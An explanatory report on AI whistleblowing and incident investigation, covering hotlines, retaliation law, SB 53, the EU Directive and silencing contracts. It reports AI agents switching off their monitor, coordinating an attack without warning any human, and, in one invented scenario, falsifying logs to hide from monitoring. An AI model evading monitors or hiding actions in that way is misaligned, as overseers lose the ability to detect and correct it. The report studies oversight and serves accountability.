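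A transcript from such a model would still list its commands and their results. An investigator at Ines's company could see that the agent had stopped the monitor, but might not know whether it had mistaken the monitor for a crashed program or meant to avoid supervision. To find out, she would have to run the model again under slightly different conditions and see when it stopped the monitor. Access to the model therefore matters more as its reasoning becomes harder to read. METR did not have access to the model behind most of the attack.

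The change also makes OpenAI's plans harder to carry out. After the break-in, OpenAI promised to monitor written reasoning wherever its models are connected to tools. That monitoring will catch less if the models write down less of their reasoning.

### Customers' conversations

The Hugging Face logs came from OpenAI's internal tests, so OpenAI could keep them without asking anyone. Logs of what customers do with a model are more sensitive, and many businesses have paid for agreements under which the AI company stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest that companies limit which customers can have such agreements.

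OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on keeping business customers' data in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic decided to keep the data for 30 days when these customers use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly lose it business, but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. On 19 August OpenAI announced a test of Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text. The conversations stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Neither that system nor OpenAI's existing zero-retention terms apply to ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

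OpenAI's design may detect misuse as well as Anthropic's does, and it protects privacy better. But it makes incidents harder to investigate, because an investigator would have only a warning signal and would need the customer to hand over the conversation. An honest company whose agent had gone wrong would probably agree, but a customer who had used the model to attack someone would not, and may have destroyed the data or the key.

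Thirty days may also be too short. At OpenAI, an agent posted the first request on the package server on 12 May, 69 days before the company linked its agents to the attack. If OpenAI had erased those logs after 30 days, it could not have traced the behaviour back to its beginning. A company can reduce this problem by keeping records much longer when its monitors flag them. In 2025 Anthropic was already keeping data for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

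### Fewer human witnesses

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests, and no employee watched them plan the attack. If 700 people had joined a break-in, one of them would probably have told a manager, the police or a journalist. METR searched the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

The same thing will happen with ordinary work as companies hand more of it to AI. An engineer who used to run safety tests herself could see an odd result that nobody wrote up. Now she may read a summary by the agent that ran the test, and she can't report what it leaves out. The agent's transcript may be the only record of the result, and perhaps only another AI system will ever read it.

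Companies have begun to set rules for what a model should do when it comes across something wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to object, ask for further authorisation or refuse to take part. Claude should also report dangerous behaviour by AI systems, including its own, to the people it is working for. It can use another channel if someone with the authority to do so has approved one, and Anthropic wrote that some models working inside the company already had such a channel. Anthropic could imagine a model reporting severe human misconduct to an outside body once it had tried everything else. For now, it wants Claude to rule that out, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec, the rules it publishes for its models, had a similar rule in 2025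 that a model should not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing.

This caution is reasonable because a model often sees only part of a situation, and someone could plant false evidence to make it accuse an innocent person. But it also means a model can raise a concern only with people the company or the customer has chosen. If an AI agent, instead of Ines, had noticed that the monitor was off, it would have told whoever assigned its work, quite possibly the manager with a release in two weeks. If he ignored the warning, the state agency could learn of it only from him or from the transcript.

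## Reporting a concern inside the company

Ines's manager read her warning and carried on, but she can still take it to someone else at the company. Most insiders try to resolve a concern internally before they go outside. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, collected past cases from the technology industry. In most cases, the person reported internally first and usually went outside only after that failed. In finance, three-quarters of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had tried internal routes first, according to a 2021 SEC report cited in *AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal to developers to publish their policies.

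An internal report can also work much faster. A senior engineer could have the monitor running again within minutes, while an agency would first have to learn what the monitor does.

### Following one report

Suppose Ines's company pays an outside supplier to run a hotline, and she fills in its web form the next morning. Her report may not reach anyone. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about possible misconduct. About a fifth had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone number, a broken web link or an email address that bounced messages. Those companies presumably thought their hotlines worked. A company can find such faults with little effort by sending itself a test report every month.

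Ines doesn't give her name. The supplier gives her a case number and a password so that an investigator can ask her questions without knowing who she is. This protects her identity only if nothing in the report identifies her. If six people knew that the agent had stopped its monitor, and one of them had already argued about it in the team's chat, her manager will guess who reported it. An investigator can make guessing harder by requesting records of several incidents at once. Ines could also give her name to one person who must keep it secret, which protects her a little less but makes her easier to interview.

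Someone then has to decide what kind of report it is and how urgent it is. NAVEX, a large hotline supplier, reported a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees for 2023, or about 80 a year at a company of 5,000. Roughly half of such reports concern workplace conduct such as harassment. A person who handles those all day may not see why a stopped monitoring program is urgent, and may forward the report to the head of Ines's own department. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee a better result, since OpenAI's incident managers did not understand why its agents' message board mattered. But a compliance officer is unlikely to judge such a report correctly without an engineer's help.

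The investigator needs access to the agent transcript and the team's messages, and should have no stake in the release. Ines needs to hear the outcome of her report. If she hears nothing for two months, she can't tell whether the company fixed the monitor, disagreed with her or lost the report. If the complaint concerns senior managers, or they refuse to act on it, the investigator must be able to take it to the board.

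The company should record when the report arrived, what the investigator examined, and the decision and the reasons for it. An agency could then check whether the company took the warning seriously. The file will be much less useful if the company deletes it along with chat messages, or asks its lawyers to run the investigation and later claims privilege over their notes.

### Sherron Watkins and the Wells Fargo ethics line

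In August 2001, just after Enron's chief executive resigned, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, sent the chairman, Kenneth Lay, an unsigned memo saying she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She soon gave her name, and on 22 August she met Lay and handed him a longer account of the partnerships that were hiding Enron's losses. She asked him not to have Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, investigate, because it had advised on some of the deals.

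Lay chose Vinson & Elkins anyway. The firm agreed with Enron not to second-guess the accounting, which was what Watkins had complained about. Its lawyers interviewed a small number of managers and auditors and concluded on 15 October that the facts did not justify a wider investigation. Enron announced its huge quarterly loss the next day. Its auditors were shredding files within about a week, and the company was bankrupt by early December.

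The chairman's first response was unusually good, as he read the memo and met its author within days. The investigation failed because the investigators had a conflict of interest and a brief that excluded the main question. A committee of Enron's directors later found that the review had lacked the scepticism such complicated deals required. By August 2001 it was probably too late to save Enron, but investors could have learned the truth some weeks sooner from an honest review.

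Branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. Some employees called the bank's ethics line. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, told CNN in 2016 that he had refused to open fake accounts, called the line and emailed the personnel department in September 2013. The bank fired him eight days later, for lateness. The bank said it did not tolerate retaliation.

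In 2017 the bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own files and found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of more than 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming their sales targets. The examiners raised the complaints with the executive in charge of the branches, but the review found no evidence that the examiners had followed up.

On its own, each complaint described an employee who had cheated, so the bank could investigate that employee and close the case. It dismissed about 5,300 people over five years and kept the targets. Together, seven hundred complaints about the same thing were evidence against the targets. According to the independent directors' 2017 investigation, the board learned the number of dismissals only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016. A board therefore needs totals broken down by cause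 and department, as well as the most serious individual cases. An AI company's directors would have little to ask about if they heard only that twelve safety reports had been closed, and not that nine of them concerned monitoring and seven of those nine came from one team.

### Laws that require a channel

After Enron collapsed, Congress made independent directors responsible for complaints about accounting. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of each listed company to have procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing, and to let employees submit their concerns anonymously. Watkins would now have an obvious alternative to sending her memo to the chairman. But the SEC left the details to companies, so there is no deadline for a reply, and the rule doesn't help Ines because her complaint isn't about accounting.

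The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many subjects and generally applies to companies with at least 50 workers. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and tell the whistleblower within three months of the acknowledgement what it has done or plans to do. It must also keep a record of the report and protect the whistleblower's identity. Each member state decides whether companies have to accept anonymous reports.

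SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers to let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a given report.

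*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, finds that employees outside the covered group can most likely use the channel to report a breach of the law, but not a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee who sends an honest but poorly supported warning could therefore lose her job if the company works out who sent it.

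For Ines, the timing would be a bigger problem than the standard of belief. The release is two weeks away, and her company could comply with SB 53 even if it sent her first monthly update after the release and informed the board two months later. A European company could take even longer to tell her anything substantive. Such deadlines suit complaints about past conduct. An AI company also needs a rule for urgent cases, such as a requirement that someone outside the product team review a serious safety report within a day and have the power to delay a release.

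### NASA's reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts read each one and phone the sender if they need more detail. They then return the part of the form that identifies the sender and remove identifying details from the rest. They send alerts to the FAA and others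 who can fix a hazard, and publish many reports in a searchable database. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Pilots also receive limited immunity. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension on these conditions:

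- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it
- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them.

Immunity is valuable because the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it. The engineer who let Ines's agent continue might explain his reasoning to a body like NASA, but not in a report his employer could use against him. Such a system could not have stopped the release, however, because NASA does not investigate whether reports are true, and nobody can contact the sender after NASA removes the names. Ines's manager would not have qualified for immunity, since he knew about the fault and continued on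 purpose.

AIWI offers AI insiders a small part of such a service. Through its Third Opinion programme, they can anonymously put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information, but AIWI cannot offer them immunity.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

At one AI company, staff might notice ten serious problems in a year and report eight of them. At another of the same size, they might notice 30 and report three. An outsider who sees only the number of reports would think the second company is safer.

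In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million reports that NAVEX had handled for more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Their 2018 summary of the work in *Harvard Business Review* linked a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use to 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that receives more reports than five in six others.

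The reports may not have caused the improvement. Honest managers probably receive more reports because staff trust them, and face fewer lawsuits because they break fewer laws. Stubben and Welch adjusted for differences such as size and financial performance, but no accounting data measures honesty directly. All the companies had also bought a hotline from the same supplier, so the study can't show what happens at a company without one. The study is good evidence that a board should worry if its hotline receives very few reports, but weaker evidence that persuading staff to report more will prevent lawsuits.

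An AI company could measure more directly how well its hotline works by taking the incidents it discovered in other ways, such as through monitoring alerts, and counting how many of them an employee had already reported. If staff knew about 20 such incidents but reported only two, the hotline is failing, however many other reports it receives.

A field experiment suggests that workers answer more honestly when they can plausibly deny having complained. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone. For some workers, the software automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so managers could not tell from a recorded complaint whether the worker had actually complained. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8%, and reports of physical harassment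 by 290%, from 1.5%. Leaving the worker's team out of the record made no significant difference.

An AI company could ask its staff each quarter whether they had seen anyone override a safety monitor, and record 20% of the "no" answers as "yes". If 240 of 1,000 answers were recorded as "yes", the true share p of staff who had seen an override would satisfy p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.24, which gives 5%, or about 50 people. The company would know that it had a problem, but not which employees had seen it. It would still need one of them to explain what had happened.

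Employees who report internally risk retaliation. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involved people who reported internally first. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers start inside, as the award winners did, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. That estimate is rough because award winners are a small and successful group, and the gap may exist mainly because a company rarely knows who has gone to the SEC. Still, the risk gives Ines a practical reason to talk to her own lawyer before she uses the hotline.

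### What the AI companies have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, contractors, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company report to its Compliance team, anonymously if they wish. In January 2026, this 13-page version replaced one that OpenAI had published in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements. The new version divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and treats them very differently.

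When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks the investigator for conflicts of interest, collects documents, conducts interviews, and normally gives that person an update within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline.

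If Ines worked at OpenAI, her treatment would depend on how someone classified her report. The policy lists a weakness in monitoring as an example of a safety concern, but classifies an intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies as misconduct. Her report could be either, depending on what her manager knew, and only the misconduct process provides for an investigation to find that out. The division makes some sense, because researchers often disagree about risk and investigating every disagreement would be absurd. But a report that a manager knowingly left a safeguard switched off should go to an investigator, even if it is unclear whether the manager violated policy.

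AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier company and counts 8 of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations as at least partly met. Anyone may use the anonymous line, so OpenAI seems not to limit it to the employees SB 53 covers. The policy does not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. It also has no appeal process and no promise that OpenAI won't claim privilege over its investigations.

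OpenAI's policy lets staff contact government agencies and legislators without telling the company. This freedom does not cover contact with private evaluators such as METR, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. The gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, an employee who works with an outside evaluator can't tell from the policy how much she may say.

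Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies it had not published. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX. According to AIWI, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the president, Daniela Amodei, if they concern him. Both are founders of Anthropic, and Amodei is the chief executive's sister. They may be scrupulous, but they are judging whether a company they helped to found has broken its own rules. Anthropic has also committed to internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which AIWI considers a first among frontier companies.

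Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. Google's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) show that it relies on its general code of conduct. xAI's policy is private and applies only to employees, according to Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). Microsoft has a general business-conduct hotline that outsiders can also use, run by a compliance office within its legal department. The Information reported that one AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies.

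The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has an outside panel grade frontier AI companies twice a year. The governance grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, cover company structure as well as whistleblowing.

| Company | Who may report | Who handles reports | Reports to outsiders | Usage figures | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
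| OpenAI | Staff, contractors, interns | Compliance, with experts | Government bodies and legislators | None | C |
| Anthropic | Staff and directors, apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer or president | Protected, according to Future of Life Institute | Some shared informally with METR | B |
| Google DeepMind | Google staff | Google's general channels | Protected, according to Future of Life Institute | None | C− |
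| Meta | Full policy unpublished | Full policy unpublished | No credit for reports to AI safety bodies | None | D+ |
| xAI | Employees only | Unpublished | Unpublished | None | F |
| Microsoft | Staff and outsiders | Compliance office in the legal department | General code of conduct | Not rated by AIWI | Not graded |

The institute's grades are a rough guide. For AI-specific provisions, it scored Anthropic's policy 10, Google DeepMind's 9, Meta's 8 and OpenAI's 6, although OpenAI had published far more than Google or Meta. The institute relied partly on companies' own survey answers, so a company can score well for protections that outsiders cannot read. The institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's October dismissals.

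None of the AI companies AIWI rated regularly publishes figures on how its channel performs. AIWI cites a 2024 study of about 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. The institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. An AI company could publish its result from such a survey without revealing anything about its models.

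### What insiders expect

AIWI has surveyed employees of frontier AI companies. Most did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using an official channel. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken the training on how to report.

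These results deserve limited weight. AIWI's campaign page quotes the survey without giving the number of respondents, and people who are already worried about their employer are more likely to answer a whistleblowing charity. AIWI and Coventry University have since started a larger project that includes staff at Microsoft AI. The finding that staff don't know the policy is still plausible, and that problem is easy to fix. Self-doubt is harder to deal with, because an engineer who isn't sure that a fault is serious needs to ask someone more knowledgeable than a hotline operator before she makes a formal report.

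### Internal audit as a contact point

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that an internal audit team could receive whistleblowers' reports. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk management works, and they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, want similar independence for any internal channel. They recommend that the board govern it, that executives and the legal team have no control over it, and that staff ideally be able to reach the board directly through it.

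WorldCom, an American telecoms company, shows why direct access to the board matters. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, began examining suspicious accounting entries. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who was responsible for the fraud, asked her to postpone the work. She went instead to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and within weeks WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses.

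Auditors also benefit from tips. According to figures Ganz and Koch cite, whistleblowing exposes 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits expose only 16.5%. An audit team that receives tips can investigate them with its existing access to the company's records and use the tips to decide what to inspect next.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Such auditors are especially hard to find for an AI company, because most trained in finance or IT, and few could tell whether an agent that stopped its monitor had crashed it by accident or done something worse. The team would need its own engineers. Someone outside the team would also have to audit the reporting channel, since the team could not credibly assess its own handling of complaints.

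An audit team would help Ines most by keeping her complaint confidential. If the auditors routinely sampled agent transcripts from every team, they could ask her manager for the one from that night without revealing that anyone had complained.

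## Legal protection from retaliation and from silencing contracts

Even careful auditors may be unable to hide Ines's identity for long. Suppose the monitor stays off, she writes to California's Attorney General, and three weeks later the company dismisses her, citing poor performance. Employers in nearly every American state may dismiss staff for any reason or none, so Ines has a claim only if a statute forbids dismissing her for what she reported.

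### How a retaliation claim works

Ines would have to prove these things:

- A protected disclosure: she told a recipient the law lists about a subject the law covers. Her letter would count if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law, for instance by ignoring its published safety framework. A post on social media would not.
- Knowledge: whoever decided to dismiss her knew or suspected that she had made the report. Companies often dispute this, and a message in which her manager guesses the source could settle it.
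- An adverse action: dismissal is plainly one, as is a demotion or a pay cut. If her manager merely stopped inviting her to meetings, a court might not think it serious enough.
- A causal link: the company dismissed her at least partly because of the report. Three weeks is suspiciously soon, but the company may have written a bad review of her in the spring.

Causation is usually the hardest element to prove, since managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone. Congress made it easier for aviation workers in 2000. Under a statute known as AIR21, an employee only has to show that her report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if the employer had other reasons. The employer can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies the same test to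 people who report fraud at listed companies, and California uses it too.

The test can change the result. Suppose a jury finds that Ines's letter played some part but thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. If she had to prove that the letter made the difference, she would lose, because the jury puts that at only 40%. Under AIR21's test the company loses, because 60% is well below the clear and convincing standard.

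In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether an employee must prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages, and regulations required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor soon recommended removing him, despite a strong performance review, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012 while it was cutting staff. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors to look for retaliatory intent.

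The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the manager's lack of hostility doesn't matter. If he moves a whistleblower because he honestly thinks she would be happier elsewhere, he has still treated her worse because of her report. This matters at AI companies, where a manager might sincerely believe that a colleague who keeps raising alarms is a poor fit for the team.

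Murray still did not get his money. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed him, the appeals court ordered a new trial because two of its three judges thought the jury instructions had defined a contributing factor too broadly. The trial judge had told jurors that it was anything that "tended to affect" the decision.

### John Barnett's seven years

John Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing builds the 787. He reported problems including sharp metal shavings falling near electrical wiring and defective parts that had gone missing. In January 2017 he complained to the Labor Department under AIR21 that managers had harassed him and blocked his career for reporting them, and he left the company soon afterwards. Boeing denied retaliating. The same year, the FAA confirmed some of what he had said about the missing parts.

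AIR21 gives the Labor Department 60 days to investigate. The department took almost four years on Barnett's complaint, then found for Boeing in late 2020. Barnett appealed to an administrative judge, who scheduled a hearing for June 2024. He died that March, at 62, during a week when lawyers for both sides were questioning him under oath in Charleston. The police concluded that it was suicide. His family sued Boeing over his death the following year and later settled.

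Barnett's case shows how hard a claim can be on the person who brings it, even where the legal test is favourable. It is not evidence that Boeing retaliated, because no judge decided that question. AIR21 did not let Barnett take his claim to a federal court when the department missed its deadline. Murray had that option under Sarbanes-Oxley and used it, but his case has taken even longer. An engineer deciding whether to report a danger will probably give more weight to cases like these than to the wording of the burden of proof.

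### Four people and four laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects whistleblowers in every industry, and the state's SB 53 adds protections for staff at frontier developers. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

Congress has so far only proposed protections for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance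 of a vote. A House discussion draft from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has a section on AI whistleblowers.

Four invented people have different problems with these laws:

- Marek, a security engineer, finds that a model falsified log entries during ordinary work to hide from its monitor. His managers agree that this makes a catastrophe more likely. SB 53 gives the company 15 days to tell the state, and after three weeks it has not done so.
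- Leila, a researcher, believes that a hospital product using her company's model will occasionally recommend a fatal dose. She expects about 20 deaths before anyone notices, and can't name a law that the company is breaking.
- Tomás tests models for a large developer as a self-employed contractor. The company left his worst results out of its published report and called the model safe.
- Grace, a safety researcher, tells an outside evaluator that her company's account of an incident omits earlier warnings.

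The table assumes that Marek, Leila and Tomás each write to a suitable government agency. The last column also assumes that all four people work in the EU.

| Person | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek | Yes | Very probably | Uncertain | Yes, if EU rules also required a report |
| Leila | Probably not | No | Probably | Only if she can point to a breach of EU law |
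| Tomás | Only if a court treats him as an employee | Only if a court treats him as an employee | Yes, but perhaps not for this subject | Yes, if the report also breached EU law |
| Grace | No | No | No | Rarely |

### Who may report, and what

Tomás lacks protection in California because he is a contractor, and both Californian laws cover only employees. Developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of faults. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but the California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists their removal among the late amendments. LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that he is really an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument.

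The federal bill covers contractors and former staff. But if Tomás worked for an independent testing organisation that partnered with the developer, he would be neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Their critique, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, comes from two nonprofits that support the bill. The EU Directive already covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for the report. Protecting relatives is useful in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

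Marek can be protected from retaliation even if he is not a "covered employee" under SB 53. The term may include most security staff, since their work helps prevent the incidents the law lists, but no court has settled its meaning. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and the company broke SB 53 by failing to report the incident. The section also protects an employee who reports that a large developer has made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework.

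Leila has no such route because the danger she found is lawful. SB 53 protects warnings about lawful dangers that amount to a catastrophic risk, but 20 deaths are too few, and deaths spread across several hospitals don't come from a single incident, as the law requires. A wrong dose isn't on the law's list of causes either. LawAI points out that even a huge cyberattack falls outside the list if a human directs the model.

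If Leila worked in New York, the state's general whistleblower law would probably protect her, because it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety and requires no minimum number of deaths. The federal bill uses almost the same phrase and adds national security. Federal civil servants have had similar protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe.

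The federal bill, though, protects Leila only if she reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues could find no such condition in any other federal whistleblower law. Her company could hold a meeting about the dosing fault, change nothing and call that an appropriate response. The condition may be meant to spare companies from complaints about faults they are already fixing, but it would be fairer to make the company prove that it had dealt with the danger than to put the burden of proof on Leila.

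The other oddity is that the bill protects reports of breaches of federal law, while the duty Marek believes was breached comes from California. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, but a model evading its monitor is not such a lapse. He would have to argue that the model itself was a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues propose adding breaches of state AI laws to the bill. This seems the most useful of their amendments while the states regulate frontier models and Congress does not.

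### Belief, remedies and penalties

All four laws can protect a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong. In America the usual standard is reasonable belief, which means that she honestly believed what she reported and that a sensible person with her knowledge could have believed it too. The Directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time. If Leila misread a dosing table and the true estimate was two deaths, she would keep any protection she had, provided the mistake was understandable. She might lose that protection if she had the correct table on her desk and never looked at it.

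The laws differ more in when courts presume that a dismissal was retaliation. In California, a dismissal within 90 days of a report under section 1102.5 creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation. The federal bill has no such presumption. The Directive has the broadest one. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, however much time has passed, and the employer has to justify its actions.

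An American who won under the federal bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Doubling the pay could still leave her short, because engineers at AI companies earn much of their income in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44 to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay received half of it in shares and was out of work for a year in which the share price tripled, she would lose roughly $278,500 in salary and shares then worth $835,500, or $1.11 million in all. If the court counted only salary as back pay, doubling it would give her $557,000, half of what she lost. She might recover the shares as other damages, but the law on this is unsettled.

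An engineer on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or leave the country. The federal bill would require her to complain to the Labor Department first and let her go to court only if it has not decided within 180 days, when she may already be living abroad. California courts can order an employer to reinstate a worker while the case continues. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include the same power, along with temporary permission for visa holders to stay and work.

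The bill's deadlines may also mislead employees. An employee has up to six years from the retaliation to sue, but must first complain to the Labor Department. That complaint follows AIR21's procedure, which allows only 90 days, so an employee who relied on the six-year period could file it too late.

A company may be able to afford losing a retaliation case. California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, plus whatever the employee wins in court. Under SB 53, the penalty for hiding an incident can reach $1 million, 100 times the maximum for retaliation. The federal bill has no separate penalty for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues suggest a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible, though they expect prosecutions to be rare.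 In the EU, each member state sets its own penalties.

### Contracts that keep people quiet

A company that never has to dismiss a whistleblower runs no risk under any of these laws. It can secure much the same silence more easily by having people sign contracts that bar them from speaking.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company, and barred them from revealing that the ban existed. If they didn't sign, they could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth nearly $2 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

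Vox reported on the agreements that May. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known of the threat to cancel earned shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel the shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the ban on criticism or take away their shares.

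OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the company would never need to carry out the threat if everybody signed. For someone with $2 million at stake, a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000, and most people would keep quiet to avoid that.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and several who did not give their names, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over AI risks, to support open criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish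 staff who go public after everything else has failed. SB 53 later gave some employees an anonymous channel inside the company, but the request for an independent recipient outside government has not been met.

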